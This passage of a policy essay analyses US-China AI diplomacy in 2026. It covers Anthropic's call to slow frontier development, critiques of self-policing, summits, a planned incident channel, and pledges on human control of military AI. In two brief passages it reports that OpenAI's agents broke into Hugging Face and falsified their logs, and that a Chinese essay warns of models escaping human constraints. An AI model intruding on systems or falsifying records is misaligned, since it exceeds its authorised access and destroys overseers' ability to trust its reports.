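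The timing of the share sales adds to these doubts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, because "he is not worried enough to delay going public." By December 1 Anthropic had sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary. Shareholders usually expect growth, so the sale may make future delays harder to justify. OpenAI put off its own share sale, saying it wanted to continue its safety work first. The American Conservative suspects OpenAI's losses were the real reason, but both explanations could be true.

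Supporters can reply that a rule can be necessary even if a company profits from it. When regulators ground careless airlines, passengers benefit as well as competitors with good safety records. The subscribers suing the companies don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei has also asked for things that a company seeking protection would normally oppose. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with every regulation.

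He would also apply his five principles only to companies at or near the frontier. That would spare most start-ups, but the few challengers that grew strong enough to threaten the leaders would face the full cost just as they caught up. A government could reduce the leaders' advantage by paying for the required tests itself or by charging each company according to its revenue.

The objection to self-policing is harder to answer. Karpf compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who earn far less than the employees they work beside may also hope to be hired by the company. The American Conservative says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as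 an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that figure is right, Accenture has a strong financial incentive to please Anthropic.

METR's record is more encouraging, since it has publicly criticised Anthropic's reports while depending on Anthropic for access. But Anthropic could withhold its most important evidence from the public, and it could end a voluntary arrangement. Amodei agrees that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Congress could meet much of Karpf's objection by having a public agency choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry, so that a company could not dismiss or reward its evaluator.

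## What the United States and China have agreed to

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and agreed that people, rather than AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The two rivals had agreed on a limit to what AI may do, though they gave up very little, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine start a nuclear war. They also created no way to check each other's compliance.

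Regular talks proved harder. The last official AI dialogue before this year took place in May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated it mainly as a way to steady relations, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington sent security officials and treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk.

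The two governments held no further talks for two years. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would resume them, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. By the time officials met in September, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and the leading companies were asking for a slowdown.

### Two refusals in September

Amodei published his call to pace the frontier on September 12. Two days later both governments reacted badly to it.

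Trump called the demand for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

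The two leaders' objections differed somewhat, although Forlini describes both as rejecting the idea. Trump objected to slowing down at all. Guo was answering a question about an essay that combined a slowdown with continued limits on China's access to chips, and he left open whether Beijing would accept a slowdown on equal terms. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told KPBS that the obvious question for Beijing to ask Washington is what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's computing power.

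Each side also saw the proposal as a trick that would benefit the other. Trump thought it would help China catch up, while the Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. A badly designed slowdown could favour either country, but not both at once, so at least one government was judging the proposal by who had made it or seemed to want it.

### The Washington summit

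US and Chinese officials held the first AI dialogue of the Trump presidency a few days before Xi arrived in Washington. It took place during a round of trade talks, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who mainly negotiate with each other over tariffs, led the two delegations.

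Trump wanted little from the summit on AI. He wrote beforehand that it would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China's position was the same. Xi was more measured, saying at the White House on September 24 that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

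The summit ended on September 25 with two results on AI. The governments set up a dialogue to discuss its risks and benefits, and they agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which differ in small ways:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | Super Intelligence (SI) | AI |
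| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but Beijing went on using its own. The disagreement is harmless while the two sides are only talking, but it would matter in a treaty. Since the American government now applies "super intelligence" to ordinary AI, a promise to limit "super intelligence" might cover chatbots or only systems far beyond human ability.

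Neither text defines what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what each side would have to tell the other.

Trump then told reporters that, despite the agreement, the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and saw no reason to share anything: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks this confidence makes Trump more willing to allow talks. He may be right, but it also makes Trump less willing to offer concessions in them.

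Chinese officials seem to have expected the next round to settle more. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, describes three topics for November:

- a shared way of grading AI risks, including a definition of serious loss of control
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a country fails to report one
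- a larger role for other countries in governing AI

The second topic is the most demanding. A penalty for failing to report an incident would make reporting through the channel mandatory, and each government would then need a way to detect incidents that the other had concealed.

### Whether the channel works

On November 10 Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also said they were setting up a direct line for prompt warnings about serious incidents. But he added that neither side should have illusions about their differences and that competition would continue, the Hong Kong news agency ET Net reported.

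Sharing test methods could be useful even between rivals. If American and Chinese engineers measured the same thing in the same way, a later agreement could refer to that measurement. Sharing would also carry some risk, because a developer could use a good test for dangerous hacking skills to learn which skills to train. Bessent was describing what he expected to happen, and neither government appears to have published any methods it has shared.

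The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set the next dialogue for November 27. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said it was due that month. As of December 5, neither government appears to have announced that it took place. Officials may have met quietly, or they may regard the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen on November 19 as the promised exchange. If neither is true, the two governments missed the only deadline in the September texts.

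There is no public sign that the incident channel works yet. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz's question about which incidents count was also still open. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents fall into two groups, accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. Her colleague Chan expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

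The best argument for the channel is that it could help the two governments tell Sisson's two groups apart. If American AI agents got into a Chinese power company's computers by accident, it would look to Beijing like an attack from the United States. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that nobody had ordered it. A phone call would help, but a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The caller would need evidence, such as records of what the agents did. OpenAI's agents falsified their logs when they attacked Hugging Face, so even an honest government might not have reliable records.

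Calls during a crisis also help only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The September summit included a separate promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, which suggests that both governments know this is a weakness.

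It is also not clear who is in charge. Testing AI models is not the job of the US Treasury or of a Chinese vice-premier responsible for trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up on decisions, an endorsement by the leaders "produces a channel rather than a process." The two countries have not yet visibly set up a channel.

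### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times.

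VOA reported that no written statement from the talks records the agreement. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against safety risks from AI and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that this account mentions no specific limits on military systems. The evidence for the agreement is therefore an interview with the US Treasury Secretary.

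Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 understanding, which was only about nuclear weapons. But it is weaker in that Biden's and Xi's governments both put the 2024 understanding in writing. It also depends on two undefined terms, "major" and "involved". Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval is enough, an army could let AI choose thousands of targets and still comply.

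Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. He worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on its recommendations. A person who has four seconds to approve each recommendation is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Outsiders would also find it very hard to check whether a weapon requires human approval, since one that does looks the same as one that doesn't until somebody uses it.

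The United States had already accepted something similar in a 2012 Pentagon directive, which called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that seven weeks before Shenzhen, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The two announcements don't contradict each other, because a human could still approve every major operation the command carried out. But they suggest that the administration expected to give up very little.

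On November 20, Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI because it "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiators would discuss them. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

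In September he had said that America needed no guardrails except a clever president, so his language had changed a lot in under ten weeks. His policy may not have changed, since at the same press conference he said that "whoever wins SI wins", nearly the same words he had used in September.

### How far the results go

Proposals for coordinated control of AI range from reporting incidents, to banning narrow uses and testing systems before release, to limiting the speed of development, to halting it. So far, the United States and China have agreed only to measures near the beginning of that range.

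| Result | Closest kind of control | Did both governments write it down? | What each side would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Ban on a narrow use | Yes | An option neither seems to have wanted |
| Dialogue on AI risks, September 2026 | None, since it is only talk | Yes | Officials' time |
| Incident channel, September | Reporting incidents | Yes, but without defining an incident | Some secrecy about failures, once it works |
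| Exchange of testing practices, November | A first step towards testing before release | No, it is Bessent's expectation | Some technical knowledge |
| Humans in major military decisions, November | Ban on a narrow use | No | Perhaps some speed in battle |
| "Joint guardrails", November | Unknown | No | Unknown |

Neither government has agreed to cancel or shrink a training run, delay a model, let in inspectors or tell the other how many chips it has. Neither has offered to limit how much it uses AI to improve AI. The United States tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. On December 1, China's commerce ministry complained about those rules and about American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

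The military understanding is the only recent result that would rule out a use of AI, and it has almost nothing to do with the danger that worries Tegmark. A country could keep a human in charge of every missile while one of its companies trained a system that nobody could control.

### What China wants

Whether these small steps could lead to larger ones depends partly on what Beijing is trying to achieve. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* argues that American companies are racing to AGI while China's strategy puts long-term development first. Official policy offers good evidence for this. A plan that China's State Council published in August 2025 called for adoption of AI devices and agents by people and businesses to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets without building anything close to superintelligence.

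China's behaviour with chips partly supports the same conclusion. Washington allows Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, yet Bessent says they have ordered few while China builds its own chip industry. A government that expected AGI in two years and thought the winner would dominate the world would probably take every good chip it could get, whereas one preparing for a contest lasting decades might prefer to support Huawei. But Beijing could also be making a mistake, or be confident that it can rent or smuggle enough chips.

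China's leading AI developers describe different goals from its planners. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Executives have reason to exaggerate their ambitions to investors and recruits, but the American race also began with companies, and the US government joined later. If a Chinese company came close to AGI, Beijing would have to decide whether to stop it, support it or take it over, and a plan written in 2025 is a poor guide to what it would choose.

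Beijing may also have begun to treat China's best models as strategic assets. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting foreigners' access to the most capable ones. That weakens an argument by Rendall and colleagues, who doubted that China was racing partly because they saw none of the secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race. So far the authorities have only discussed such limits, and Chinese companies still give many of their models away.

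Chinese officials have two worries about AI safety. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, warned about AI "in the hands of hostile forces" in an essay published the day after Amodei's. He was worried about foreign spies and hackers using American models to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, and about threats to the country's "political, institutional, and ideological security". A government with these fears wants better defences, and perhaps its own powerful models, more than it wants a joint slowdown.

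The second worry is much closer to Tegmark's. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

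Party officials read *Qiushi* for guidance, so the essay is harder to dismiss as diplomacy than a speech to foreigners would be. But it also supports Beijing's case for a larger role in writing the world's rules, and the party gave up nothing by publishing it. It is still the best available evidence that people near the top of the Chinese system take loss of control seriously, though it doesn't show how many of them do or what they would give up to prevent it.

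China has promoted its own plans for global governance for several years. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi has called for a framework built around developing countries. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants both countries to report incidents and share ways of testing models, but says that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that America alone had defined. That would exclude an entente of the kind Amodei described in 2024, but not a treaty that bound both sides equally.

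This evidence suggests that a secret Chinese sprint to superintelligence is less likely than many Americans assume, at least for now. It is a much weaker guide to what China would do if the United States stopped. A government that is content to follow a few months behind a leader, copying its methods cheaply, might behave quite differently if it could take the lead.

### The politics of a pause in Washington

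Some members of Congress want to go much further than either president. In November, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote that Congress should first restrain the leading labs by urgently pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence, VOA reported. She was reposting an essay by Alexandr Wang, a co-author of MAIM who is now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang had written that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

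Others have proposed narrower measures. Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a halt to building new AI data centres. In September 2025, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a Senate bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to a government testing programme before release. Their bill is milder than a pause, but it shows that concern about AI doesn't follow party lines neatly.

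President Trump is an obstacle to both legislation and a treaty. In Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, which he called "almost completely good", though he also said it has "some bad elements" and "we have to watch it". Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. A treaty needs the president to negotiate it and two-thirds of the Senate to approve it. Trump could make a less formal agreement with Xi by himself, but the next president could abandon it just as easily.

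Democrats won both chambers in the elections of November 3, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. From January they will be able to hold hearings on AI and decide which bills come to a vote. They are still far short of a two-thirds majority, and not all Democrats share Ansari's view. The result could even make a deal with China harder. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises Beijing.

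American voters are more cautious about AI than their president. Most adults think it is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026. A year earlier, a survey of 2,000 adults by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proved safe. The institute campaigns for that position, so its wording deserves some suspicion, but AP-NORC, which does not share that motive, found similar unease. KJZZ reported that voters from both parties also showed their opposition to unlimited data-centre growth at the midterms.

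None of this measures what people would accept in return for a slowdown. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still want the United States to stay ahead of China, and Trump aims his argument at such people. A politician who supports a pause has to explain why China would pause too, which is one reason the talks with Beijing matter in US politics.

### The call for a global framework

On November 23, four days after the Shenzhen meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, Al Jazeera reported. He wanted independent oversight to support it.

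The United States and China want different things from the UN. China likes a forum in which developing countries have a large majority, and wider participation was one of the three topics that 玉渊谭天 listed for the dialogue with Washington. Trump would almost certainly reject a UN framework, given his words about "globalist regulation". The UN General Assembly could adopt one without American support, but its resolutions generally can't bind a country, and a framework that didn't apply in California would exclude most frontier AI companies.

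A year is also very short for a negotiation among nearly 200 governments. Guterres's term ends on December 31, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep the deadline. The call may help modestly by giving smaller countries something to ask of Washington and Beijing. Nothing the two have agreed to so far would protect those countries from an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory.

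### Are small steps a beginning or a substitute?

Supporters of small steps think that governments have to learn how to cooperate. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take as their model the regular talks between the American and Chinese armed forces about accidents at sea. They find that such talks can last if officials meet on a fixed schedule, keep to a narrow subject and see some practical value in them. Sisson likewise told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more.

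Some Cold War agreements developed this way. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial test ban less than two months later. Limits on missiles followed in 1972. This sequence is only weak evidence that the earlier agreements led to the later ones, since the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments into wanting all of them. But after a frightening AI accident, officials who had already agreed on what an AI incident is and learned whom to call about one could negotiate a stricter deal faster than officials who had never met.

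The maritime talks also show that an unrelated dispute can halt such arrangements. China suspended them in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. The AI dialogue began as part of the trade talks, and the current trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, so a dispute over rare earths or tariffs could end the dialogue too.

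Sceptics reply that a government with no intention of limiting its AI would have agreed to everything on the list. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved close to the most the relationship can support. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

When a government agrees to a step that barely constrains it, observers learn little about whether it would accept real limits on its AI. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that it would. A government willing to accept limits is 95% likely to agree to an incident channel, and an unwilling one is 80% likely to, because the channel demands so little. After seeing the government agree, the observer should raise the estimate from 20% to only 23%. Suppose instead that the government admits foreign inspectors to a data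 centre, which a willing government would do half the time and an unwilling one only 5% of the time. The estimate should then rise from 20% to 71%. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would also make admitting inspectors much stronger evidence than agreeing to a channel.

The sceptics are right that the autumn's results are weak evidence that either government would accept a limit on speed. Trump's remarks are direct evidence that, at least in September, his would not. Supporters are right that there is some evidence, though thin, that the two countries are becoming better able to make an agreement if they ever want one. In August they had no working dialogue on AI, and by November the American president was talking about joint guardrails with China.

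Some fairly easy steps would show more about whether the two governments are serious than another joint statement would. They could publish a definition of an incident, name the office at each end of the channel, run a drill, and separately test the same model and compare results. None of these steps would slow either country down, but a government interested only in appearances would probably not bother. Trump and Xi have their next chance to agree to them on December 14 and 15, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).
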